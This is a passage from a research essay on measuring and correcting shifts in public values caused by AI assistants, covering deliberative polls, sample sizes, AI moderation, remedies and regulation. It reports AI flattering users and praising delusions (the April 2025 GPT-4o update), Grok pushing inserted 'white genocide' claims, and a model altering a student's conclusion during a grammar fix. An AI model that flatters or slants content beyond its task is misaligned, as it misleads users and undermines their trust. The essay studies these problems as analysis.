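Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, describe America in One Room, a poll of American voters that took place in Dallas in September 2019. It followed the usual steps:

1. The organisers recruit members by lot. Here they took 523 registered voters from a nationally representative survey panel.
2. Members answer a questionnaire before they see any material. These members rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).
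3. They receive a briefing with arguments for and against each option. An advisory committee with differing views had checked it for balance and accuracy.
4. They discuss the options in small groups with a moderator. The organisers assigned people to groups at random, with about 13 in each.
5. They put questions to experts who disagree with one another.
6. They answer the first questionnaire again.
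7. A control group, here 844 people, answers both questionnaires without deliberating.

Moderators should not express opinions, add outside information, take a show of hands or push for consensus, according to the guidelines summarised in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026). They should not correct false statements either, so catching errors is left to the briefing, the experts and the other members.

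The control group shows how far opinion moved in the rest of the country over the same days. Grönlund and Herne point out in *Experimental methods* that a control group can also hold an ordinary discussion without the special features of deliberation, which shows whether those features matter. A panel on drift would also benefit from another group that reads the briefing but has no discussion. If that group's answers shifted as much as the panel's, the briefing alone probably produced the verdict.

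A panel on a change in values would need different questions from a panel on taxes. Suppose the evidence shows that people now take a family quarrel to an assistant before they take it to a relative. A member might like that quarrels end sooner but object that an app started offering help without being asked. Organizers should therefore ask members separately whether the new habit is acceptable, whether the way it came about is acceptable, and what they would give up to reverse it.

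### Whether a verdict lasts

Deliberation can change people's judgements a great deal. In America in One Room, 26 proposals sharply divided Republicans and Democrats beforehand, and the two parties' average positions moved closer on 20 of them. Some changes reached 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the most hard-line immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The control group hardly changed.

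Ten months later, the members' policy views had moved much of the way back, and they showed no clear lasting change compared with the control group. Fishkin and colleagues argue that the poll is still sound as consultation, because its purpose is to learn what people recommend while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards memories fade, and people return to their usual friends and news.

That is a good answer for a tax proposal, but a weaker one for a change in values, which members have to keep living with. If they accept the change on Sunday but object to it again by the following summer, it is hard to say that they endorse it. The organizers of a panel on drift should question members again after about ten months and publish both sets of results. They should also test whether members still remember the main facts, to distinguish those who have forgotten the evidence from those who remember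 it and have changed their minds.

The weekend did have other lasting effects. A year later, the members favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a civic awakening, since members also followed the campaign more closely and knew more about politics. They found no sign that differences in dropout between the two groups explained the gap. The effect is still surprisingly large for a single weekend, and I would not rely on it much until another poll produces the same result.

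### Most panels on AI have judged rules

Since 2023, thousands of people have deliberated about AI, mostly about what AI systems should be allowed to do. In *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report on a chatbot forum that Meta ran with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) covers the next one, on AI agents that carry out tasks for their users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a further forum on agents, which six companies joined, including Microsoft and PayPal. The forum's members wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing.

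Other panels had different sponsors. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* concerns a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, such as those about housing or health care. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes Collective Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project gathered 1,000 people to draft principles for AI. *Gen(Z)AI* (Hayes, Linley-Mota and colleagues, 2026) presents policy recommendations from a series of youth forums in Canada, including one on chatbots.

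| Panel | Members | What they judged | AI's effect on values or norms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta forum, 2023 | About 1,600 in four countries | How chatbots should behave | Hardly |
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 | Principles for AI | No |
| Meta forum, 2024 | About 900 in five countries | How agents should treat users | No |
| AI policies, 2025 | 254 Americans, 52 of them from Colorado | A law on automated decisions | No |
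| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | 503 in the US and India | What agents may do, and with what safeguards | No |
| Meta forum on wearables, 2025 | About 550 in the US and India | Who should set rules for AI glasses | Partly |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | More than 6,000 in 70 countries | How people use AI, trust it and live with it | Yes |

The 2023 forum touched on norms in one question, about whether people should be able to use a chatbot in their relationships with others who don't know about it. Gelauff and colleagues also list a 410-participant American deliberation from 2025 on AI for teenagers, but found no publication about it.

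The forum on wearables came closer to asking whether people endorse a change. According to Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* (2026), one of its guiding questions was how expectations of privacy evolve as the devices spread. After deliberating, 16.0 percent of the 319 American members supported today's use of AI glasses that automatically choose when to record, and 16.2 percent supported their use in an imagined future, ten years away, in which many people wear them (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Some members worried about losing their critical thinking and autonomy.

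Asking people to judge a norm before it arrives is useful because it records their judgment before they get used to the norm. But imagining a street full of people wearing AI glasses is different from growing up around them, and people may be poor at predicting what they will come to accept.

The Global Dialogues include questions about the effects of AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* describes seven rounds, one every other month, in which people answered questions through an AI-enabled interface. The project's research director, Zarinah Agnew, reports that nearly one person in five considers it acceptable to form a romantic relationship with an AI, and that more than one in ten would consider doing so if AI became advanced enough. Asking such questions often enough can show whether a norm is changing, but not whether people would endorse the change if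 they knew its cause.

None of these panels appears to have given its members evidence that AI had shifted people's values and then asked whether they approved.

### Using past polls to judge an assistant's influence

Past deliberative polls offer an indirect way to judge whether an AI assistant's influence is legitimate. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) reason that a model's influence is more likely to be legitimate if it moves people's views in the same direction as a fair discussion would. They took 65 proposals from four American polls and had 4,088 people each talk to one of six AI models for about ten minutes. Three-quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest discussed travel.

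Average views on the proposals tended to move in the same direction as in the original polls. Views in the travel group did not, so discussing the proposals probably caused the shift. But the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale, while the conversations with AI left it almost unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may agree with their users more than a person with opposing views would, though they did not test this.

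A model can also move people in the same direction as a poll by using faulty arguments or presenting only one side, as Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* They therefore treat a mismatch as a warning sign and do not want companies to train models to match the polls. The proposals in the polls also concern policies such as tax reform and ranked-choice voting, so judging a shift in how people weigh career against family would require new polls.

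The polls lose value as facts change, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration. But the polls' age also has one advantage. Two of the four date from 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so AI assistants can't have shaped the standards their participants used to judge. A programme that held new polls now on questions about values would create the same kind of record for later use.

### What 150 people can show

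If 150 members are a random sample and about half of them accept a change, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25 / 150) = 0.08

or 8 percentage points. If 62 percent accept it, the share of the whole public that would do so after the same deliberation is probably between 54 and 70 percent. At least 58 percent have to accept it before the panel can claim to speak for a majority.

A panel this small can't measure the shift itself. A shift of 0.1 SD adds only about 4 points to the share of people above the old midpoint, which is well within the margin of error, and comparing two panels is even harder.

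| Members in each panel | Margin of error for one panel | Difference that two panels would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 points | 16 points |
| 300 | 6 points | 11 points |
| 500 | 4 points | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 6 points |

Discussion slightly widens the margin of error, because members of the same small group influence one another. If 5 percent of the variation in final answers lies between groups of 13, the margin for 150 people grows from 8 points to about 10.

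Support can also rise because people who had no opinion form one. In the forum on wearables, support for letting people decide for themselves how to use AI glasses in public rose by 8.7 points, but the average rating rose by only 0.3 points on the ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The share without an opinion fell by 9 points, so the extra support seems to have come largely from people who previously had no view. Surveys should measure the shift, and the panel's briefing should include the results.

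### Who turns up, and what they hear

The margin of error assumes that the people who attend resemble the people who don't. Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* describes a deliberative poll on drug policy and fuel taxes. The organisers needed a random sample of 30,000 Finns to recruit 671 participants, about one in 45. Organisers can match a panel to the public on age, sex and education, but people who give up a weekend to talk about politics may still be unusually patient or opinionated.

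AI use is the most important characteristic to match in a panel on drift. Meeting online spares people the journey and helps carers to attend, as Gelauff and colleagues note, but it can exclude people who are uneasy with technology, who may also be the people assistants have influenced least. Organisers should ask about AI use when they recruit, set quotas for it, and offer a way to attend in person. In America in One Room, Fishkin and colleagues checked for self-selection by comparing members with the control group before the event. The two groups did not differ significantly on five of seven questions about political knowledge, and they held almost the same opinions of people who disagreed with them.

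Briefings are a more serious problem. Experts have to choose what goes into them, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that nobody can make that choice from a "view from nowhere". A briefing on drift is especially hard to word. Most members will probably object if it says that AI "manipulated" people into caring about success, but most may approve if it says that AI "helped them discover" ambition. The briefing also has to explain how strong the evidence for a cause is without sounding alarming or dismissive.

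The results of the company forums should be interpreted with caution. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compared ten national samples from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025. In every sample, more people said that AI had a positive effect on their lives after deliberating than before, with increases of 1.1 to 11.8 percentage points. People may have become more positive because they learned something, but the way the forums were run may also have influenced them. The forums concerned products of the kind that Meta makes, and in 2025 more than half of the American members also prepared with a chatbot that answered questions about the briefing. The lab's report compares members with the control group before the event, but it doesn't show how the control group's view of AI changed.

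A company whose product is under suspicion should not organise the panel or choose the experts. Organisers could also have people with opposing views write two versions of the briefing and test them in a survey before the panel meets. With 1,000 readers for each version, the survey would usually detect a 6-point difference in verdicts. The briefing isn't ready if the wording alone causes a larger difference.

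Members also influence one another. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) cites some studies in which discussion reduced polarisation and others in which polarisation increased, depending on who was in the group and how the discussion worked. Deliberative polls reduce the pressure to conform by mixing people at random and having them answer individually. Organisers can check whether this was enough by publishing the result for each small group. If a dozen groups heard the same evidence and half ended up almost unanimously in favour and half almost unanimously against, the overall figure of 50 percent would mean very little.

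### Letting AI run the discussion

Human moderators are expensive and hard to train in large numbers, so researchers have tried to automate their work. The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, published in *Science* in 2024. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain how it worked in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Up to five people each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible statements of the group's common ground. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and the system used these predictions to simulate an election. The group members criticised the winning statement, and the machine revised it.

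The experiments took place in 2023 with 5,734 British participants, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). About 56 percent preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. When the machine revised a statement, it gave minority views more weight than their numbers warranted. The researchers checked whether any bias in the statements had shifted people's opinions and found no sign that it had.

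Researchers have since questioned whether the machine was designed for the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the objection that optimising for consensus conflicts with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea of deliberation. It also cites an argument that the choice of training data and voting method builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues, some of whom built the machine, add that participants never spoke to one another directly and that people would struggle to check a statement that combined 1,000 opinions.

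The public body needs to know how many people object and why, so a panel on drift should not look for common ground. If assistants tend to favour personal success, a language model that words the group's view of that tendency may also favour personal success. Abdulhai and colleagues found that a model could reverse a student's conclusion when asked only to correct the grammar. Members might not notice a smaller change in a statement that five of them had supposedly written together.

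Simpler automation carries less risk. Stanford's online platform runs the queue of speakers, limits long speeches and encourages quiet members to talk. It also selects which approved arguments to suggest when a group has neglected them, but it doesn't summarise the discussion. In the Finnish poll, the organisers randomly assigned members to this platform, a video call with a human moderator or an in-person meeting, and opinions moved in the same direction in all three. Gelauff and colleagues cite a trial in Nepal with mostly similar results. However, neither discussion was about AI, and in the forum on wearables, 20 percent of American members agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions.

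AI systems that take part in the discussion have had mixed results. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two randomised experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, on a bot that raised arguments the group had not considered. The researchers had prepared the bot's explanations in advance, which limits what a model can add unnoticed. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) found that an AI facilitator made more information available to groups but may not have changed how they weighed it. Participants also found the AI more distracting than a human facilitator.

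AI moderation may keep away some of the people a panel on value drift most needs to hear. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. A panel judging AI's influence should use human moderators, with software only to keep time and manage the speaking queue.

AI also cannot replace the panel members. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built 498 simulated people from the survey answers of real participants in a South Korean poll on two nuclear reactors. The simulated people reproduced neither the real panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed, and having them debate did not reliably help.

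### When members' own standards have moved

A fair panel of real people can still give a misleading verdict if AI assistants have already changed the values its members judge by. A briefing cannot fully solve this, because members will judge it by those same values.

Two proposed designs could at least reveal the problem, but no published panel on AI appears to have used either to judge a change in values.

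#### Proposal: the same briefing for new panels every few years

A programme would write a briefing once, film the experts' answers, and show both to a newly drawn panel every three or four years. Suppose that 40 percent of members in 2027 find it acceptable for people to take family quarrels to an assistant first, and that 60 percent of a new panel do in 2031. With 150 members on each panel, a 20-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Because both panels saw the same evidence, the standards members apply to it or their experience of assistants must have changed.

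This does not show which panel was right. The 2031 members know more about living with assistants, but the 2027 members were less used to them. Still, the public body would know not to treat the later approval as independent support for the change. It could show the later panel a recording of the earlier members explaining their objections and ask for a second verdict. If most members still accept the change after hearing the best case against it from people who had lived with the older norm, their approval is stronger evidence that they endorse it.

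Meta's forums are the closest thing so far to a repeated panel. Among their American members, the share who said that AI had a positive effect on their lives fell between 2023 and 2025, from 49.8 to 38.2 percent before deliberation and from 54.4 to 47.2 percent after it. With 393 members in 2023 and 319 in 2025, the drop before deliberation is clearly larger than chance would explain, while the drop after deliberation is about equal to its margin of error. But one forum discussed chatbots and the other discussed AI glasses, with different briefings, so nobody can tell whether the results differ because the public's standards changed or only because the subject did.

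By 2031, some of the facts in an old briefing may also be wrong, and its examples may seem quaint to members. The programme could give a random half of each later panel a short update and compare the halves, though it would need about 300 members to detect even a 16-point difference. It should also start with two panels at the same time. Kroner Dale and colleagues admit that their method assumes another random sample would have changed its mind in much the same way. If two panels in 2027 disagree by 15 points, a 15-point change by 2031 is weak evidence of a real shift.

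#### Proposal: parallel panels of heavy and light users

The second design is quicker. A programme would recruit one panel of people who consult AI assistants every day and another of people who rarely do, and give both the same briefing in the same month.

| Heavy users | Light users | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the change | Accept the change | The best available sign of an endorsed change |
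| Reject it | Reject it | Drift, and a strong case for correction |
| Accept it | Reject it | Use may have changed people's standards, or people who liked the change may use AI more |
| Reject it | Accept it | Heavy users may have met harms that light users have not |

The third result is the worrying one and the hardest to interpret. Recruiting both panels from a long-running survey would help, because organisers could match heavy and light users on the values they reported years earlier. They could also recruit only daily users and ask a random half to stop using AI for some weeks before the panel meets. That would remove self-selection, but not necessarily the effect of earlier use.

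Separate panels also prevent heavy users from hearing from light users. Similar people may reinforce one another's views, which would make the two panels look further apart than the two populations are. It would be better to let each panel reach a verdict alone, then mix the members and ask them all again. If the gap closes, the two groups probably lacked each other's information. If it remains, they probably disagree about what matters. Detecting a gap of 10 points would take about 390 people in each panel.

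This design becomes less useful over time because light users of AI are becoming scarce and are themselves influenced by AI through the people around them. Both panels could eventually accept a change that neither would have accepted in 2020. Only a panel that started early and was repeated over time could reveal that.

### When nobody acts on the verdict

Panels on AI have had little formal power. Members of a 2025 citizens' assembly on AI at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, called for immediate action because AI was perhaps developing too fast for politics. Their report offers its proposals "in the hope that they will be well received". Meta says its product teams receive briefings on the results of the wearables forum, but this does not commit the company to act on them.

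Ignoring a panel can be legitimate, since its 150 members are not elected, their verdict has a margin of error, and a parliament may have good reasons to disagree. But a government or company can also praise only the verdicts it agrees with and ignore the rest. Before selecting members, the public body should therefore promise to publish the verdict with the minority's objections, and to state by a fixed date whether it accepts the verdict and why. It should also tell members what it has the power to change, so that they don't spend a weekend deliberating and reject a shift in values, only to learn that nobody can order a company to alter its assistant.

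## Correcting a shift once it is found

Suppose tests suggest that AI assistants caused a shift in values, and a deliberative panel rejects the change. Someone then has to change the tool, help people recover what they have lost, and keep the ability to undo the correction in case it is a mistake. These are separate tasks, and a company can change its tool without anybody recovering. For example, when researchers switched off X's algorithmic feed, users' political views did not shift back to a comparable degree.

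Companies can change an assistant within days if they know what is wrong. They did so twice in the spring of 2025.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by scoring its answers and adjusting the model to produce more answers like those that score well. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, the company added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that this and several other changes together probably weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

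Before release, the update did well in automated tests of the model's behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but none of the tests measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update.

- **Thursday 24 April:** The release began, and it was complete by Friday.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation.
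- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- **Friday 2 May:** The company published a detailed account of what it had missed.

The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI was watching its own data, but people outside the company also noticed the problem. VentureBeat (2025) reports that users, AI experts and former executives complained that ChatGPT praised almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI promised to test for flattery before future releases and to hold back any model that behaves badly, even if users like it.

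### Grok's claims about South Africa

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering questions about baseball and video games with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Grok replies publicly on X, so anyone could see the pattern. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), *New York Times* journalist Aric Toler documented it the same day. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photograph from a dog show and received the same claims. Because the replies were nearly identical, she concluded that somebody had written the response into Grok's instructions.

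xAI fixed the problem on Wednesday and explained it late on Thursday. Arab News (2025) reports the company's account, which was that an employee had changed the system prompt without permission at 3:15 that Wednesday morning. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, require a review of every change, and set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock.

Published prompts help outsiders, but they don't show everything that shapes an assistant's answers. In February, xAI had admitted to a similar unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, which stopped it from naming Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of misinformation. The Decoder found that Grok's answers on the subject were still softer after xAI removed the instruction. The company may have used other controls, such as further training, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

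### Why slow drift is harder to correct

In each incident, a single strange conversation was enough to raise suspicion. The companies could also restore a version from a few days earlier, and users had had little time to change. Slow drift offers none of these advantages. Users are unlikely to complain about a reply that spends one sentence too many on salary, and the GPT-4o case suggests that relying on their ratings can make matters worse, since users rated the faulty version more highly.

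A company can also miss slow drift because it usually compares a new version with the previous one. Suppose each of ten updates adds 1 percentage point to the share of advice that puts career first, and the company investigates only changes of 3 points or more. Every update passes, and the share rises by 10 points. If the company also compared each update with the version that preceded all ten, the third would trigger an investigation.

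After finding such a change, the company can't simply go back ten versions, because it would lose two or three years of improvements in accuracy and security. It has to correct the slant in the current model, then repeat the audit questions on the corrected version to check whether the slant is gone and whether anything else has changed.

### Changing how an assistant answers

The easiest remedy is to amend the written principles that a company uses to train its models. OpenAI released the April update even though it already had a principle against flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that an entire section of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, was about flattery. A new principle about career and family would therefore need its own test, and someone with the authority to stop a release that fails it.

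More varied answers might work better against a slant that nobody intended. With the job offer, for example, an assistant could vary which considerations it puts first, so that one user reads mostly about money and the next mostly about the partner. The slants would partly cancel out across the population, as they do when people get advice from different friends. But two people in the same position would get different advice. No published trial appears to have tested whether varying answers keeps a population's values from shifting.

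If users can choose an assistant's style, they may choose the flattery that a correction is meant to remove. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users, and it has since added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report five studies with 3,075 people. When participants could choose among response styles, most chose the flattering one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. After three weeks with a flattering assistant, participants were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family.

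Limits on flattery change how a model behaves, but users like the result less. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested the same model under different instructions, both on standard questions and with about 400 people.

| | Told to put accuracy first | No special instructions | Told to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user's stated view | 54.8% | 71.7% | 89.5% |
| Correct answers under pressure from the user | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |

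People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the version without special instructions. It didn't help them write better emails. In policy discussions, its users changed their opinions about as often as other users, but they were more likely to lose some confidence in their views. Each study had about 50 people per version, so moderate differences could have gone undetected.

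*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also found that people had more trust in a flattering model's ability and integrity. A company that limits flattery may therefore lose users to one that doesn't, which is a reason to apply a limit to all companies at once.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the assistant's answer. In the job case, the assistant could ask which way the user is leaning and why before it offers any considerations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews the evidence on this technique, called "cognitive forcing". Making people commit to a judgement first reduced their tendency to accept AI advice automatically, more reliably than adding explanations did. But three versions of the technique failed in a study of 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. Most of the successes involved single decisions,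 and the review found no test of the technique against manipulation in longer conversations.

An assistant might also strengthen people's ability to reflect. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a guided conversation with an AI raised people's scores for intellectual humility, roughly the readiness to accept that one might be wrong. The gain was 0.41 SD relative to a control group and had not faded after 14 days. This is encouraging, but the conversation is also an instance of AI changing people's outlook, so a programme that used it as a remedy should ask people whether they endorse that change too.

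Whatever the remedy, the company should first give it to a random group of users and survey both them and users who don't have it. If the original shift was 0.1 SD and the remedy reverses half of it, a panel survey would need about 7,500 people in total, split between the corrected and uncorrected versions, to detect the reversal reliably. Although that is a large survey, it would include only a tiny share of a major assistant's users.

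### Helping people recover

Pausing AI use is the remedy with the best evidence, though that evidence concerns social contact, not values. Zhao and colleagues found that people who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely. When the researchers asked how their social lives had changed, about 42 percent of the answers described an improvement, another 42 percent little or no change, and 9 percent a worse or mixed result. Two weeks after the pause, these people reported using AI less than the comparison group did. However, among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the researchers detected no difference in use between the two groups, so a pause may change how people think about their AI use more than how much they use it.

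Zhao and colleagues doubt that giving up AI entirely is practical or desirable, and a small diary study suggests why it is hard to do alone. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, ten heavy users in South Korea went without language models for four working days. Several felt more ownership of their work, but some put tasks off until the study ended, and some hesitated to ask others for help because they expected to be a burden. One said that even their professor now told them to use AI to get paperwork over with. If a whole office or school paused together, people would at least have others to ask, and nobody would fall behind by taking part.

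Regular practice without AI could protect abilities that people would otherwise lose. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had people solve fraction problems with or without an assistant and then three more alone. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, which analysed 585 people, those who had used the assistant solved 71 percent of the final problems and the others solved 77 percent. The loss was concentrated among people who had mostly asked for answers, who solved 65 percent, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints. People chose how to use the assistant, so this doesn't prove that hints are harmless, but it is a good reason to test assistants that offer hints before answers.

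*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm. After finishing a task with an assistant's help, participants answered questions about it unaided, and people with less education did slightly better than those who had never had the assistant. But because the questions were about the same task, people could reuse what they had just learned, whereas the fraction experiment tested participants on new problems.

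Neither experiment lasted longer than one session, and neither involved the skills closest to people's values, such as settling a quarrel or deciding whom to disappoint. A school could have pupils practise these skills without AI, for example by discussing a dilemma in pairs before anyone consults an assistant. The school would have to measure whether this helps.

### Whether effects fade when use stops

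If the effects of AI use fade quickly, stopping the cause may be enough to correct the shift. The available studies mostly follow people after a single conversation, and their results vary widely. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) recontacted people in Britain a month after they had discussed politics with an AI model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with participants after 5 to 10 months.

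| What people had discussed with AI | Time since the conversation | Share of the first effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| A personal dilemma (Rahman and colleagues) | About six minutes | Too little to detect |
| Moral scenarios (Teng and colleagues) | Two weeks | At least as much as at first |
| Political issues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion*) | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Political issues (*AI out-persuades expert humans*) | 5 to 10 months | About 14% |

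The last two rows suggest that attitudes fall back quickly at first and then much more slowly. If 60 percent of the remaining shift disappeared every month, about 0.01 percent of the original shift would be left after ten months. In the longer study, 14 percent was left (1.9 percentage points, down from 12.9). The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in many ways. The lasting effect of one conversation is therefore small, but someone who keeps using an assistant may add to it every week.

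Nobody appears to have tracked people's broad values after they stopped using an AI assistant that they had used in ordinary ways for months. A programme therefore shouldn't assume that correcting the assistant will reverse the shift. It should survey people roughly one, six and twelve months after the correction, and plan further help if the shift persists.

### Keeping the power to reverse

Reversing a shift requires an earlier model to return to, so companies should keep copies of old models even after they stop offering them. Outsiders can't keep these copies themselves. When OpenAI removed the last ChatGPT version of GPT-4o from its developer interface in February 2026, it left a copy of GPT-4o from November 2024 there, but no dated copy of the version it removed.

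Human services need spare capacity for the same reason. Suppose a counselling service used to see 1,000 people a month, but 900 of them now ask an AI assistant instead, and the service has cut its staff to match. If the assistant has to stop giving them advice and half of the 900 come back, the service will have 550 clients a month and staff for 100. A health authority could pay for some counsellors to remain available, as it does for hospital beds that are empty in most weeks.

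A choice of providers lets people leave an assistant they distrust, but this helps only if the alternatives differ. All three models that Rahman and colleagues tested pushed people toward personal focus, so switching between them would have achieved little. Switching is also harder for someone whose assistant has stored years of conversations. A right to transfer those records would help, though the new assistant might then start with the same picture of the user.

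*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to judge how well prepared a country is for risks from AI. It measures the country's vulnerability, its ability to cope with a shock, and its ability to adapt over the longer term. The researchers used it to assess Australia's preparedness for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but not for changes in values. They lacked an agreed level of preparedness to compare Australia with.

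A government could extend the framework to value drift. It might measure vulnerability by the share of people who consult a single assistant about personal decisions. The ability to cope would depend on how many counsellors and teachers could step in. To assess the ability to adapt, the government could check whether the country has long-running surveys and a body with the power to order a correction.

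### What the law covers

Three sets of rules in force in December 2026 deal with manipulation or dependence.

| Rule | What it does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (since February 2025) | Bans manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the exploitation of vulnerable groups, where they distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm | A slant that nobody intended, or a change in values without a clear harm |
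| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (published July 2025) | Commits companies that sign it to assess and reduce serious risks from their most advanced models, including harmful manipulation | Gradual side effects of ordinary advice, and help for people already affected |
| California's SB 243 (since January 2026) | Requires safeguards for companion chatbots, mainly against suicide and harm to minors | Most dependence among adults, and any effect on values |

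Article 5 applies if a manipulative technique distorts behaviour, even if that was not the aim, and a recital to the Act mentions harms that build up over time. But a regulator would still have to identify a manipulative technique, show that it seriously impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, and connect that decision to significant harm. Article 5 would almost certainly not cover an assistant that emphasises salary slightly too often.

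The code describes harmful manipulation as a strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, a description that fits a propaganda campaign better than a habit of phrasing. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still assess serious risks under the AI Act, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

SB 243 requires operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it is unclear how far it covers a general assistant that people use for both work and companionship. It doesn't require anyone to measure dependence.

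These rules mostly concern deliberate manipulation or acute harm. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, which is easier to regulate and more likely to provoke a backlash. That may hold for a company with an agenda, but it is little help with a slant nobody intended. The DSA, which requires OpenAI to assess wider risks from ChatGPT, may come closer to addressing such a slant, depending on how the Commission applies it to ordinary chat.

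### Whose values the correction imposes

Anyone who can correct an assistant's slant can also introduce one. A change to the system prompt caused Grok's outburst, and OpenAI used the same kind of change to tone down ChatGPT's flattery. A ministry that ordered assistants to say more about family might call this restoring balance, while many citizens would see it as propaganda.

Narrow remedies reduce this danger. If an update made advice more career-minded, the company can remove that change, which is easier to justify than adding arguments for family life. Having the assistant ask users what matters to them is narrower still, because it lets them weigh the options themselves. No remedy is entirely neutral, since undoing an update restores whatever slant the older version had. The body that orders a correction should therefore publish what will change and the evidence that AI caused the shift,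 along with the panel's verdict. Companies should do the same when they act on their own, and should disclose changes to training as well as to prompts.

### When users want the old assistant back

People may resist a correction because they like the assistant as it is. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company restored the old model within days. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. If ChatGPT had at least 500 million users, that would still be about half a million people. A correction might meet similar protests, although OpenAI wasn't trying to correct a shift in values.

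For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 29 percent mentioned users' rights, and 28 percent mentioned the lack of an equivalent. Only about 2 percent of all the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. The protesters were a small and committed group, so these figures do not show how most users felt.

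How a company makes a change may matter as much as the change itself. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the first week of the #keep4o protests. When people described the change as forced or imposed, 52 percent of their posts also made claims about rights, compared with 15 percent when they said little or nothing about losing a choice. Only 31 posts described the change as forced or imposed, so this evidence is tentative. In February 2026 the movement again complained of broken promises and too little notice in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026).

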